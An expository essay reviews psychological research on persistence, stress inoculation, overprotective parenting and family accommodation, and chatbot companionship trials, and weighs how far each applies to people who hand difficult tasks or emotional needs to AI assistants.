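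The students with hard anagrams had also failed more often, so they may have persisted because they were used to failing. To check this, the experimenters matched each of them with a second student, who got an easy anagram whenever the first had solved a hard one and an impossible anagram whenever the first had failed. The second group had the same record of success but solved only easy anagrams, and they gave up sooner. So people seem to learn persistence when their hard work succeeds, not when they fail at something impossible. An assistant that merely refused to help a struggling beginner probably wouldn't teach persistence either.

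The effect can spread to quite different tasks. Students who had worked on a mix of anagrams, mathematics and visual problems later wrote longer and better essays than students who had done the same number of problems of one kind. But most of this research comes from Eisenberger's own laboratory, and much of it measures behaviour soon after the training.

His experiments are better evidence that hard work builds persistence than that easy rewards destroy it. In one, children in the second and third grades chose between copying nonsense words for a large payment and doing nothing for a small one. Over the next several days, some earned money for demanding counting, memory and shape-matching tasks, others earned money for easy versions, and a third group did no tasks. When they faced the original choice again, the children who had done the demanding tasks chose copying more often than before.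 The other two groups chose it about as often as they had at the start.

Being paid for easy work therefore didn't make the children lazier than before, but they missed the improvement that the others made. This suggests that an assistant might leave a person's persistence unchanged while depriving her of chances to strengthen it. That would matter more for a child than for an adult who learned long ago to keep trying.

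People can also learn to work hard in some situations and not in others. In another of these experiments, two experimenters took turns asking students to find differences between cartoons. One always asked for five differences and the other for only one. When students later had to write a short essay, they wrote more and better for the experimenter who had asked for five. If people respond to assistants in the same way, someone might give up quickly at a screen where an assistant used to give answers but still persist at the piano. Liu and colleagues tested everyone on the same screen, minutes after the assistant disappeared, so their results can't show how far the effect spreads.

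## Whether manageable stress builds resilience

Resilience means keeping or regaining normal functioning under stress, for example after a bereavement or during a frightening illness. It differs from persistence, since a person can persist at a fraction problem without being under much stress. Kalisch, Russo and Müller (2024), in *Neurobiology and systems biology of stress resilience*, judge resilience by whether someone's mental health holds up or recovers quickly, given what she has been through, rather than treating it as a personality trait, as psychologists once did. Judging it by outcome makes it hard to measure, because a person whose life has gone smoothly may look resilient only because she hasn't faced much stress.

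A person who hands an AI assistant every difficult email and every task she might fail at may miss small stresses that would have prepared her for larger ones. Researchers use the term "stress inoculation", by analogy with vaccines, for exposure to brief, manageable stress meant to improve later coping, and they have studied it in monkeys, rats and soldiers. That research doesn't involve AI assistants, so it applies to them only by analogy.

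### Two kinds of stress inoculation

The psychologist Donald Meichenbaum developed stress inoculation training, a form of cognitive behavioural therapy with three phases. First, the trainer and client work out what the client finds stressful and how she reacts. She then learns and rehearses ways of coping, such as relaxing or talking herself through the situation. Finally, she uses them in gradually harder situations. Someone who is afraid of public speaking might give a talk to her trainer, then to three friends, then at work.

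Animal researchers use the same name for a simpler procedure. They expose an animal to brief stress, usually when it is young, without teaching it how to cope, then return it to its normal life and test it later. Even if monkeys benefit from this, it doesn't follow that Meichenbaum's training works, or that stress without training would help people.

The Swedish armed forces use severe but controlled stress to train personnel who might be taken prisoner. *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?* (Wisén, Larsson and colleagues, 2022) reports on 53 trainees who had a week of lessons and then spent about 24 hours as captives. Instructors shouted at them, isolated them and interrogated them. The instructors also secretly adjusted the pressure and guided the trainees so that anyone who didn't fail completely would finish each interrogation with a success.

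The trainees' levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose, in one group to several times normal, and several people froze. Wisén and colleagues couldn't test whether the training protects people later, because that would require some trainees to be captured afterwards.

### Ten weeks of separation in young monkeys

The best-known animal experiments use squirrel monkeys. In *Nonlinear relationship between early life stress exposure and subsequent resilience in monkeys*, Parker, Buckmaster and colleagues (2019) compared 62 of them under five conditions. They left some monkeys undisturbed and took each of the others out of its group for an hour a week for ten weeks, starting when it was about four months old.

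| What happened each week | Monkeys | Stressors | Later anxiety, compared with undisturbed monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 | – |
| Left the group with its mother | 10 | 1 | Lower |
| Left the group alone | 11 | 2 | Lower |
| Had an injection with no drug in it, then left alone | 11 | 3 | About the same |
| Had an injection of an anti-anxiety drug, then left alone | 10 | 3 | About the same |

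Ten weeks after the last separation, each monkey spent half an hour a day for five days in an unfamiliar cage with its mother and some toys. Monkeys that had experienced one or two stressors came to cling to their mothers less and explore the toys more than the undisturbed monkeys did. Their cortisol also rose less after the first day. Parker and colleagues combined these measures into one anxiety score, which fell and then rose again as the number of stressors increased. They call this a J-shaped curve. It is roughly Zohar and colleagues' inverted U turned upside down, because it plots anxiety rather than benefit.

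The monkeys with three stressors were no more anxious than those with none. So the experiment suggests that adding stress can cancel the benefit, but it doesn't show that too much stress left these animals worse off than no stress.

Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the monkeys came from two cohorts. Those with one or two stressors had taken part in the team's earlier studies, and those with three belonged to a later cohort. Each cohort had its own ten undisturbed monkeys, and the two undisturbed groups behaved alike. But the later cohort included no monkeys that went through the separations without an injection. The injection may have made the stress too great, or the later cohort might not have shown the benefit even without it. Parker and colleagues did not repeat the milder conditions because several studies had already found the benefit and they wanted to use fewer animals.

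The group given the anti-anxiety drug alprazolam comes closest to testing what happens when someone removes the distress from a challenge. Parker and colleagues suspected that feeling anxious during the separation helps a young monkey learn to calm itself. If so, a drug that dulls the anxiety should also prevent the learning. They chose a dose that had reduced signs of stress in 12 other monkeys.

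As Parker and colleagues had predicted, the drugged monkeys later behaved like the undisturbed ones. But so did the monkeys given an injection without the drug, except that they explored more on the last of the five days. There was therefore little benefit for the drug to remove, and the researchers found "only very modest support" for their idea. They suggest repeating the comparison with the mother present, which would reduce the number of stressors.

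Even if the result were clearer, the drug would still differ from an AI assistant. The drugged monkey remained separated from its group and only felt less anxious about it, whereas an assistant that does a task for someone removes the whole situation. The monkeys that left the group with their mothers had company throughout and still ended up less anxious than the undisturbed monkeys, so support during a stressful hour doesn't necessarily remove the benefit.

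Some of the effects seem to last. *Seeding Stress Resilience through Inoculation* (Ashokan, Sivasubramanian and Mitra, 2016) reports that monkeys that had been through brief separations showed better self-control at 18 months and more curiosity at two and a half years. But researchers have used many different stressors and tests, and Ashokan and colleagues found no agreement on which animal experiments model stress inoculation in people well.

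Rat pups separated from their mothers for three hours a day over two weeks grow up more reactive to stress, while pups separated only briefly grow up less reactive. At least some of that benefit seems to come from the extra attention a mother gives her pup when it returns after a short stressful episode, rather than from the stress itself. Researchers who looked for the same explanation in monkeys did not find it.

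### Stress that an animal can end

In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks in an experiment designed to isolate the effect of control. One group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received shocks with the same timing as those of a paired dog in the first, but could not end them. A third group received no shocks. All the dogs then went into a box where they could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks learned to jump as well as those that had received none. The dogs with no control mostly failed to learn.

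The dogs in each pair had received identical shocks, so the difference must have come from whether a dog could end them. Seligman and Maier also found that dogs first given shocks they could end did not become passive after later shocks they couldn't end. They called this protection "immunization".

For decades, Seligman and Maier thought that dogs given shocks they couldn't escape became passive because they had learned that nothing they did made any difference. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, now argue almost the opposite. They say that long exposure to shock makes animals passive by default, and that detecting control prevents this. The evidence comes from rats that could stop shocks to their tails by turning a wheel. When researchers silenced part of the rats' prefrontal cortex, the rats turned the wheel just as well but later became as passive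 as rats with no control. Activating the same region in rats that had no control protected them from becoming passive.

The protection can last and extend to a different kind of stress. Adolescent rats that had learned to stop shocks were still protected eight weeks later, as adults. In another experiment, rats that had control over shocks were protected a week later, when other rats defeated them in a different part of the building.

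Almost all of this research used males. Female rats learned to turn the wheel equally well but gained no protection, apparently because they turned it out of habit. When researchers used a drug to shift them towards goal-directed learning, control protected them too. Control also left some effects of shock unchanged, including the rise in stress hormones. In people, perceived control may matter as well as actual control. Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, found that perceived control predicted people's emotional reactions to stressors even after accounting for the control they really had.

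Control can't be the only thing that helps, though. The squirrel monkeys couldn't end their hour-long separations. Ashokan and colleagues also describe an experiment in which male rats became less prone to helplessness after three sessions of inescapable shock with rest days in between. Perhaps animals can also benefit from stress they can't stop if it ends soon and leaves them time to recover.

These findings don't clearly count against AI assistants. Someone with an assistant has a good deal of control, because they can end a difficulty by typing a question almost as reliably as a rat can end a shock by turning its wheel. The worry holds only if people gain nothing from control they exercise by getting something else to do the work. That might be true, especially if they come to credit the assistant rather than themselves. But the rat experiments don't test it, because no rat could choose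 between ending the shock itself and getting help.

### Hardship in people's lives

Researchers can't ethically assign people to have a difficult childhood, so most human evidence comes from surveys. The best known is *Whatever does not kill us* (2010), a multiyear American study by Seery, Holman and Silver. It asked a national sample about adverse events over their whole lives, such as serious illness, violence and bereavement. People who had experienced some adversity reported better mental health and well-being than people who had experienced either a great deal or none. They were also the least affected by recent misfortunes.

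Seery's team later found a similar pattern in the laboratory. In *An Upside to Adversity?* (2013), people with a moderate history of adversity responded less negatively to pain and had more favourable bodily reactions while taking a test. The laboratory allowed a fairer comparison because everyone faced the same stressor, whereas in a survey one person's recent misfortune may be much worse than another's.

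None of this proves that adversity caused the resilience. Adults who report no adverse events are unusual and may differ in other ways. Some may have few relatives or friends to lose, which could itself make them less happy. Others may have forgotten events or prefer not to mention them.

Hulbert and Anderson (2018), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger*, suggest one way that hardship could help. They taught students pairs of words, then showed them some of the first words again and told them not to think of the second. Students who reported more childhood trauma later forgot more of the words they had suppressed, perhaps because they had more practice at pushing away unwanted memories. But the study compared existing groups of students, so the trauma may not have produced the skill.

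Psychologists call it "steeling" when past hardship weakens the effect of new hardship, and "sensitisation" when past hardship strengthens that effect. Kok, Twisk and colleagues (2021) looked for both in *Steeling or Sensitizing?*, a study of 2,069 Dutch adults aged 55 to 84 when it began. The more negative events people had been through, the less a recent event was associated with an increase in their depressive symptoms, which looks like steeling. But people with more past events also had more symptoms overall, so their smaller reaction to a recent event did not mean they were better off.

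Part of the steeling may come from the researchers' use of the logarithm of people's symptom scores, which treats equal proportional changes as equal. If a death in the family raises one person's score from 4 to 6 and another's from 10 to 12, both gain two points, but the first score rises by 50% and the second by only 20%. If people with more past losses start with higher scores, they will seem to react less even when they gain just as many points. Kok and colleagues also found less steeling among people who felt in control of their lives. This doesn't fit easily with the research on rats, though nobody can control a death in the family.

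Other studies found no benefit. Siltanen, Pynnönen and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood adversities and home atmosphere as determinants of resilience in old age*, studied 1,176 Finns born between 1934 and 1944. Those who had faced more adversity as children coped slightly worse with stressful events in old age, scoring about half a point lower on an 18-point scale for every 1.7 additional adversities. However, Siltanen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the data, which could miss a benefit limited to people with one or two adversities.

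In *Sense of Coherence and Stress-Related Resilience*, Mc Gee, Höltge and colleagues (2018) tested for a curved relationship between adversity and how 238 older Swiss adults rated their ability to manage difficulties and balance good experiences with bad ones. They found no sign that moderate adversity went with higher ratings. *The accumulation of adverse life events across the life course* links more adverse events with more depressive symptoms and lower life satisfaction.

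The case for steeling in people is therefore weak. Some people probably learn from hardship, but the surveys don't justify letting bad things happen to anyone for their own good. They are also a poor guide to small difficulties, since surviving a violent attack is quite unlike getting through a hard week of homework.

### Courses for soldiers and emergency workers

Trials of resilience training can test cause and effect more directly. *Pre-deployment programmes for building resilience in military and frontline emergency service personnel* (Doody, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28 randomised trials. Training improved resilience in five of the eight trials that measured it, but significantly reduced symptoms of post-traumatic stress in only two of the eight that measured them. One trial reported that untrained people had nearly seven times the risk of post-traumatic stress disorder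 that trained people had, but this difference appeared only after adjusting for differences in mental health before deployment. Doody and colleagues advise "modest expectations" of such training.

Di Nota, Bahji and colleagues (2021) report slightly more encouraging results in *Proactive psychological programs designed to mitigate posttraumatic stress injuries among at-risk workers*. They reviewed 42 studies covering 3,182 workers and found small to moderate improvements in symptoms and well-being, which tended to be temporary, but no significant reduction in sick leave. According to the *Protocol* for a later review, ten of the 42 studies had no control group. People in those studies might have improved without the training, so the average probably overstates the training's effect.

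Wild, El-Salahi and colleagues (2020) ran a large trial in England, reported in *Evaluating the effectiveness of a group-based resilience intervention versus psychoeducation*. They randomly assigned 430 police officers, paramedics, firefighters and search-and-rescue workers to either a group resilience course of six two-and-a-half-hour sessions or six short online modules about stress and mental health. The group course did no better than the modules on any measure, either when it ended or three months later.

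This is good evidence against that course but weak evidence against stress inoculation. The course taught people about stress, negative thoughts and relaxation, and its outline includes no practice in a stressful situation. Many of the other programmes were based on mindfulness, relaxation or information, so they left out the part of Meichenbaum's method in which people face the stressor. To test that part, researchers would need to teach everyone the same coping skills, have only some people practise them under pressure, and follow both groups through real emergencies.

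### How far ordinary effort resembles useful stress

Keeping stress brief and allowing time to recover has the most consistent support in animal studies. The monkeys were away for an hour a week and then went home, and short separations helped rat pups while long ones harmed them. Control over the stress has the best causal evidence, though mostly from male rats. Coaching is central to Meichenbaum's method and sensible in principle, but the trials combine it with so many other things that its own contribution is unknown.

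A hard mathematics problem has most of these features. It is brief, the pupil can solve it by her own effort, and she can take a break or get help from a teacher. But it usually isn't very stressful. Parker and colleagues think that early stress builds resilience only if it is challenging enough to cause real anxiety for a short time. Kalisch and colleagues note that people may not need to change to deal with challenges they can easily meet. Doing one's own spreadsheets gives practice with spreadsheets, but none of this research suggests that it would help someone cope with a divorce.

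The comparison is closer when a task is frightening as well as difficult. Suppose Leila's landlord wants her to pay for damage she didn't cause, and she dreads confronting him. She could have an assistant write to him and handle his replies. That would end her distress quickly, much as a family does when it rearranges its life around an anxious child, which psychologists call accommodation. Or she could work out her argument with the assistant, rehearse the call with it playing the landlord, and then phone him herself. This would follow Meichenbaum's three phases quite closely. If stress inoculation works for people, the call should leave her better prepared for the next confrontation, but no trial has compared these two ways of using an assistant.

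Letting the assistant handle the landlord could still be the right choice. Kalisch and colleagues count seeking help as a way of being resilient if it works and doesn't undermine future coping. They warn that frequent reliance on help can make people dependent and weaken their sense that they can act for themselves. In their view, resilient people have several ways of coping and choose one that fits the situation. Watching a film may be a good way for an airline passenger to cope with a storm, but not for the pilot. If Leila has a week to find a new job and already knows how to stand up for herself, she loses little by handing over the dispute. If she has never confronted anyone and always hands such things over, she has no other way of coping.

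## What overprotective parenting shows about too much help

When an assistant deals with Leila's landlord for her, it does roughly what a parent does by phoning a teacher for a nervous child. Psychologists have studied children whose parents do this often. Their research is the closest we have to long-term evidence about a helper who is almost always available, although parents differ from assistants in important ways.

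Overparenting, or helicopter parenting, means protecting, helping or directing a child more than is appropriate for the child's age. *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring's Mental Health* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the typical behaviours: solving a child's problems for her, giving too much advice, and keeping her away from challenges she could manage. A father who phones a university to query his 20-year-old's grade is probably overparenting, but one who ties his toddler's shoes is not. Ordinary support also helps a child, but it leaves her something to decide and do.

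A parent can be affectionate without solving a child's problems, and can control a child without helping, for instance by forbidding things. Gao, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Helicopter Parenting and Emotional Problems in Chinese Emerging Adults*, describe helicopter parenting as high in warmth and control and low in support for the child's independence. A study that finds harm from this style may therefore have found the effect of being controlled rather than of being helped.

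### Small correlations

Hu and colleagues combined 44 studies of 21,607 people, most of them young adults. People who reported more overparenting also reported more symptoms of depression (a correlation of 0.20) and anxiety (0.16).

These correlations are small. Squaring them shows that overparenting accounts for about 4% of the differences between people in depression and less than 3% in anxiety. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that about 56 of 100 students whose parents hover more than the typical parent would have more depressive symptoms than the typical student, compared with about 44 of 100 whose parents hover less. If hovering and depression were unrelated, the figure would be about 50 in each group. For anxiety, the figures would be about 55 and 45.

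Overparenting was also linked to slightly higher life satisfaction (0.09). The link was clearest in studies outside the West, where Hu and colleagues think children may see a very involved parent as caring.

Even the small correlations with anxiety and depression may not mean that the parenting caused harm. About 83% of the studies measured everything at one time, and most relied on young people's own accounts of their parents. Someone who is depressed may remember her parents' behaviour more harshly. Her parents may also have stepped in because she was already struggling. Or they may hover because they are anxious themselves, and may also have passed on genes that make anxiety more likely.

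*A Systematic Review of "Helicopter Parenting" and Its Relationship With Anxiety and Depression* (Vigdal and Brønnick, 2022) covers 38 studies of adolescents and adults. Most found a link between overprotective parenting and anxiety or depression. But only five followed people over time, and in none did researchers watch the parents, so Vigdal and Brønnick declined to conclude that overprotection causes either condition. Of the ten studies specifically on helicopter parenting and anxiety, five found no direct relationship.

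### Whether anxious children attract protection

Gao and colleagues tried to find out whether helicopter parenting comes before or after emotional problems. They surveyed 418 Chinese university students two, four and fourteen months after they enrolled. Students with more emotional problems later reported more helicopter parenting, but those with more helicopter parenting did not later report more emotional problems. The researchers concluded that helicopter parenting is more likely to be a reaction to a young person's difficulties than a cause of them.

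That conclusion is a little too firm, because between the second and third rounds the coronavirus pandemic began and the researchers changed their anxiety and depression questionnaires. *The longitudinal relationship between helicopter parenting and depressive symptoms among university students* also surveyed Chinese students three times, and found that those who reported more helicopter parenting at the start had more depressive symptoms at the end.

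Both studies mostly compare students from different families. *Helicopter Parenting and Youth Affective Well-Being* (Wang, Boele and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each student's reports over time. Every two weeks for an academic year, 350 first-year students in Hong Kong reported on their mothers' behaviour and their own feelings. After a mother had hovered more than usual, her child felt less free and less close to other people, and students who felt that way then tended to be in a worse mood. However, hovering had no direct effect on later mood, and the students did not come to feel less competent. The last result matters for the comparison with AI because the worry about assistants is mainly about competence.

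Twin studies offer another way to test whether controlling parents make children anxious or anxious children make parents controlling. If mothers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the children's genes are probably influencing how the mothers behave. *Does childhood anxiety evoke maternal control?* (2010) describes 265 pairs of eight-year-old twins whose mothers joined them in a task with a drawing toy while observers rated how controlling the mothers were. The children's genes accounted for about 63% of the differences in control. Children whose mothers were extremely controlling reported more anxiety, and most of the overlap between control and anxiety was genetic. So the anxious children had probably led their mothers to be more controlling.

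A Swedish study, *Testing Different Types of Genotype-Environment Correlation* (2008), reached the same conclusion about mothers who were emotionally overinvolved. But the effect can be small. *Internalizing behavior in adolescent girls affects parental emotional overinvolvement* (2010) followed Swedish twins from about age 16 to about 20 and found that daughters' genetic tendency towards anxiety and low mood explained only 2.7% of the heritable part of their parents' later overinvolvement. It found no such effect for sons.

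Children clearly influence how much their parents protect them. Overprotection may also affect children, but the correlations can't establish that it does. Surveys of AI users have the same problem, because people who already lack confidence may use an assistant more.

### How relief keeps a fear alive

The evidence is stronger on accommodation, which is narrower than overparenting and covers only what parents do to spare an anxious child distress. They may speak for a shy child, stay at a birthday party with a clingy one, or repeatedly answer the same worried question. *Family Accommodation and Separation Anxiety* reports that 95% to 100% of parents whose children have anxiety disorders do this, so it is hardly a sign of unusual or bad parenting.

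Suppose Sam, aged nine, panics when he has to sleep alone, and his father lies down beside him until he falls asleep. Sam calms down within minutes, and his father feels better because the crying has stopped. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement: people repeat an action because it ended something unpleasant. Sam becomes more likely to call out, and his father more likely to come. But Sam doesn't find out that his fear would have faded or that he could have fallen asleep alone, so he is just as frightened the next night. Therapists treat anxiety by having people face what they fear in manageable steps. Sam's father means well, but his help keeps Sam from doing this.

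The father's relief matters here. *Empowering Anxious Parents to Manage Child Avoidance Behaviors* notes that the more a child's anxiety distresses parents, the more they accommodate it. They may be calming themselves as well as the child.

Avoiding one activity can also lead a child to avoid others. In *Intervention for school anxiety and absenteeism in children (ISAAC)*, a parent whose daughter was avoiding school recalls thinking that the girl would recover if the family kept her comfortable. Instead, she dropped one activity after another, and "it just cascaded and made everything harder".

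A few studies have followed accommodation over time. Aaron, Conran and Kiel (2026), in *Family Accommodation and Preschool Dysregulated Fear Interact to Predict Child Anxiety*, studied 138 children and their mothers. Children whose mothers accommodated them more at age four were more anxious at five, after adjusting for their anxiety at four. The link was strongest in children who were very shy in situations that most of the others found fairly easy. But the mothers reported both the accommodation and the anxiety, so a mother who worries a lot might have rated both highly.

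Bertelsen, Himle and Håland (2022), in *Bidirectional Relationship Between Family Accommodation and Youth Anxiety During Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment*, avoided this problem by asking 73 Norwegian adolescents about their anxiety and their parents about accommodation at each of ten therapy sessions. When parents had accommodated more than usual, the adolescent tended to be more anxious at the next session (a standardised effect of 0.11). When the adolescent had been more anxious than usual, parents tended to accommodate more by the next session (0.23). The researchers had expected accommodation to have the larger effect. Their results fit a loop in which anxiety and accommodation increase each other, with the adolescent's anxiety probably having the stronger influence.

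### Treating children through their parents

If accommodation helps keep a child anxious, training parents to do less of it should make the child less anxious, even if the child never sees a therapist. Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues tested this in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety* (2020), with 124 children aged 7 to 14 who had anxiety disorders. They randomly assigned 60 children to twelve sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, the best-established treatment. For the other 64, only the parents had sessions, in a programme called Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions, or SPACE.

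SPACE worked about as well as standard therapy, in the sense that its results were not worse by more than a margin the researchers had set. Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* (2020) reports that about 60% of the children in each group no longer met the criteria for any anxiety disorder, according to evaluators who didn't know which treatment each child had received.

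Accommodation fell in both groups, but it fell further after SPACE. Standard therapy didn't treat the parents, so the drop in that group may have happened because less anxious children ask for less rescuing. After SPACE, the change had to start with the parents, because the therapist never met the child. This makes the trial much better evidence than the surveys are that parents can affect a child's anxiety by changing how they help.

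The study is limited because only 97 of the 124 children completed all the sessions and assessments, and no group went untreated, so some children might have recovered without help. The results also don't imply that parents should have training on top of a child's own therapy. *A Qualitative Study of Participant Feedback* reports that adding parent training to standard therapy has not improved short-term results.

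Some children may also do better with one treatment than the other. In *Moderators of response to child-based and parent-based child anxiety treatment*, Lebowitz, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the trial's data and found that standard therapy worked better for children whose mothers showed little negativity towards them during a puzzle task, while SPACE worked better for some of the children whose mothers showed more. This pattern appeared in parents' ratings of their children's anxiety, but by the children's own ratings, those who happened to get the treatment predicted to suit them did no better than the rest.

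In SPACE, parents keep helping, but in a different way. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes the steps. Parents first learn to make supportive responses, which acknowledge the child's fear and express confidence that the child can cope with it. They then choose one accommodation to reduce, make a detailed plan, explain it to the child in a letter, and stick to it before moving on to another. Sam's father might write that he knows the nights are frightening, that he is sure Sam can manage them, and that from Monday he will say goodnight at the door.

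Parents in the trial learned to rescue less and support more at the same time, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. It doesn't show that children would have improved if their parents had simply stopped helping.

### How an assistant differs from a parent

None of these studies involved AI, so their relevance to assistants depends on how closely an assistant resembles a parent, and in some respects the resemblance is poor.

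The people in the accommodation studies were children and adolescents, most of them with anxiety disorders. An adult who has spent twenty years sleeping alone, making phone calls and going to job interviews has already learned most of what accommodation would stop a child from learning. The analogy with AI assistants therefore fits young teenagers better than their parents, but the concern still applies to adults. Hu and colleagues found a stronger link between overparenting and anxiety in young adults than in adolescents, perhaps because help that suits a 12-year-old is excessive for a 20-year-old. Whether help is excessive depends on what the person could do without it, and an assistant often has little information about that.

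Parents also have authority over their children that an assistant doesn't have over its users. One item on Gao and colleagues' questionnaire is "My parent makes important decisions for me", and a student can't easily stop a parent who does. In Wang and colleagues' study, hovering mothers left students feeling less free. A tool that follows its user's instructions seems unlikely to have that effect, and might even make people feel freer. The evidence on overparenting is therefore least useful for judging AI when it concerns control, which may be the most harmful part of overparenting.

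Authority also helps parents stop accommodating their child. When Sam's father says goodnight at the door, Sam can't turn to a different father, but a user whose assistant declines to write a difficult message can switch to another assistant in seconds. Parents have a reason to stop, too, because accommodation makes them lose sleep and sometimes miss days of work. An assistant doesn't get tired, so its user can keep asking for help for years without anyone needing that to change.

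Helicopter parents often act before the child asks. Wang and colleagues asked students how often their mothers had "tried to solve a problem for you before you even experienced it". Most chatbots wait for a request, although software that drafts a reply as soon as an email arrives is closer to this kind of parenting. Accommodation is different because anxious children often ask for it, but it can still harm them. A child who begs to stay home has chosen the help in a sense, but largely out of fear. The same could be true of an adult who asks a chatbot for reassurance every evening.

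Helping someone do a task is also different from doing it for them, as Leonard and colleagues found when adults took over young children's tasks. A parent usually chooses between the two for a child, whereas someone using an assistant usually chooses for themselves, as Leila would when dealing with her landlord.

Vigdal and Brønnick argue that overprotective parents also give their children the message that they can't look after themselves. A child has good reason to believe this, because few people know her better than her parents do. An AI assistant will write the same letter for a nervous teenager as for a trial lawyer, so its help isn't evidence that the teenager couldn't have written the letter herself. She may still conclude that she couldn't if she notices that she never writes one without the assistant. Similarly, Sam can come to believe that he can't sleep alone just because he has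 never tried, even if nobody tells him so.

The comparison with overprotective parenting is useful, but narrower than the phrase "helicopter AI" suggests. It fits best when a person uses an assistant to avoid something she fears and could learn to handle. The research on accommodation gives no reason to stop handing over dull emails to save time, because that isn't avoiding a fear. But someone who hands over every email that might start an argument is in much the same position as Sam. If SPACE is a guide, an assistant would help her more by taking her worry seriously and helping her write the first email herself than by simply refusing, though no trial has tested either approach.

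## Comfort and company from chatbots

An anxious person can ask a chatbot for reassurance every evening, and a lonely person can talk to one for hours at night. The chatbot replies at once, seldom disagrees and needs no comfort in return. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, in which a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year and 4% did so daily. Most of these users turned to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, not an app made for companionship.

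Talking to a chatbot may comfort people. They may also come to depend on it, so that they miss it or find it hard to stop. And they may get worse at bearing distress or dealing with other people without it. Any of these effects can occur without the others. Suppose Frank, a widower, talks to a chatbot every night. He may enjoy it and miss it when it's down, yet cope with a family quarrel as well as he ever did. We could tell whether the chatbot had weakened him only by comparing how well he copes without it now with how well he coped before he used it.

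### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. These outcomes cover dependence and, loosely, comfort, but not how people coped without the chatbot.

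None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, described some advantages of voice over text, so older summaries may differ. About 330 people used each of the three modes, so the trial could easily have missed a small difference. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether using one makes people more or less lonely.

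More worryingly, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and socialised less. This is a correlation, because Fang and colleagues didn't assign the amount of use. Loneliness may have led people to talk to the chatbot more, or a bad month may have caused both.

Longer surveys have the same weakness. 404 Media describes one that questioned more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and found that those who used chatbots more were lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about a year. It links continued companionship to lower well-being through reduced contact with people. But only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey, and statistical corrections can only partly make up for that loss.

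### Warmer and colder versions of one model

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, which each person talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. To make the versions, the researchers found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, then added or subtracted it in measured amounts. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own, and showed a personal interest in the user. The coldest was formal and distant.

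| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mood after a conversation | 2.5 points higher | Comfort |
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points higher | Comfort |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Dependence |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher | Dependence |
| Depression, anxiety and well-being after the month | No detectable difference | Lasting benefit or harm |
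| Loneliness and social connection after the month | No detectable difference | Lasting benefit or harm |

The first four rows use 100-point scales, so these differences are modest. They also depended on how warm the model was. People found a moderately warm model more engaging than a very warm one, and became more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 commercial and open models on the same scale and found that the typical 2025 release was already fairly close to the most appealing level.

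Repeated exposure affected enjoyment and attachment differently. Warm versions were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, people grew sadder about the conversations ending, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose the model. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", as it does in some addictions. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the model more while liking it less.

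People are sad when a good holiday ends, so sadness at losing something isn't necessarily a bad sign. Kirk and colleagues worry because people also felt less understood by the model as the weeks went by, whereas friends usually feel more understood as they grow closer. This is reasonable evidence of mild dependence without lasting benefit. The study didn't find that warm models harmed mental health on average, but it ended when the conversations did, so it couldn't show how people managed afterwards.

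In another trial, companions appeared less habit-forming. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games were the stronger habit.

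### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how people manage once an assistant is gone. The researchers randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services.

Those who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely (by 0.16 standard deviations) and felt more competent and more in charge of their lives (by 0.18 each).

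Of these people, 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so the experiment offers little evidence about losing a companion. It does suggest that practical help can displace company. Some people asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. But 42% of those who described their social lives during the two weeks reported little or no change.

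The effects are small enough that other explanations matter. Participants knew which group they were in, and people may feel capable simply because they have just managed two weeks without a tool. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though the results held when the researchers adjusted for this.

Losing AI for two weeks didn't measurably worsen people's emotional state, which counts against the idea that ordinary users would struggle emotionally without it. However, Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so they missed those who couldn't bear to give it up and might have coped worst.

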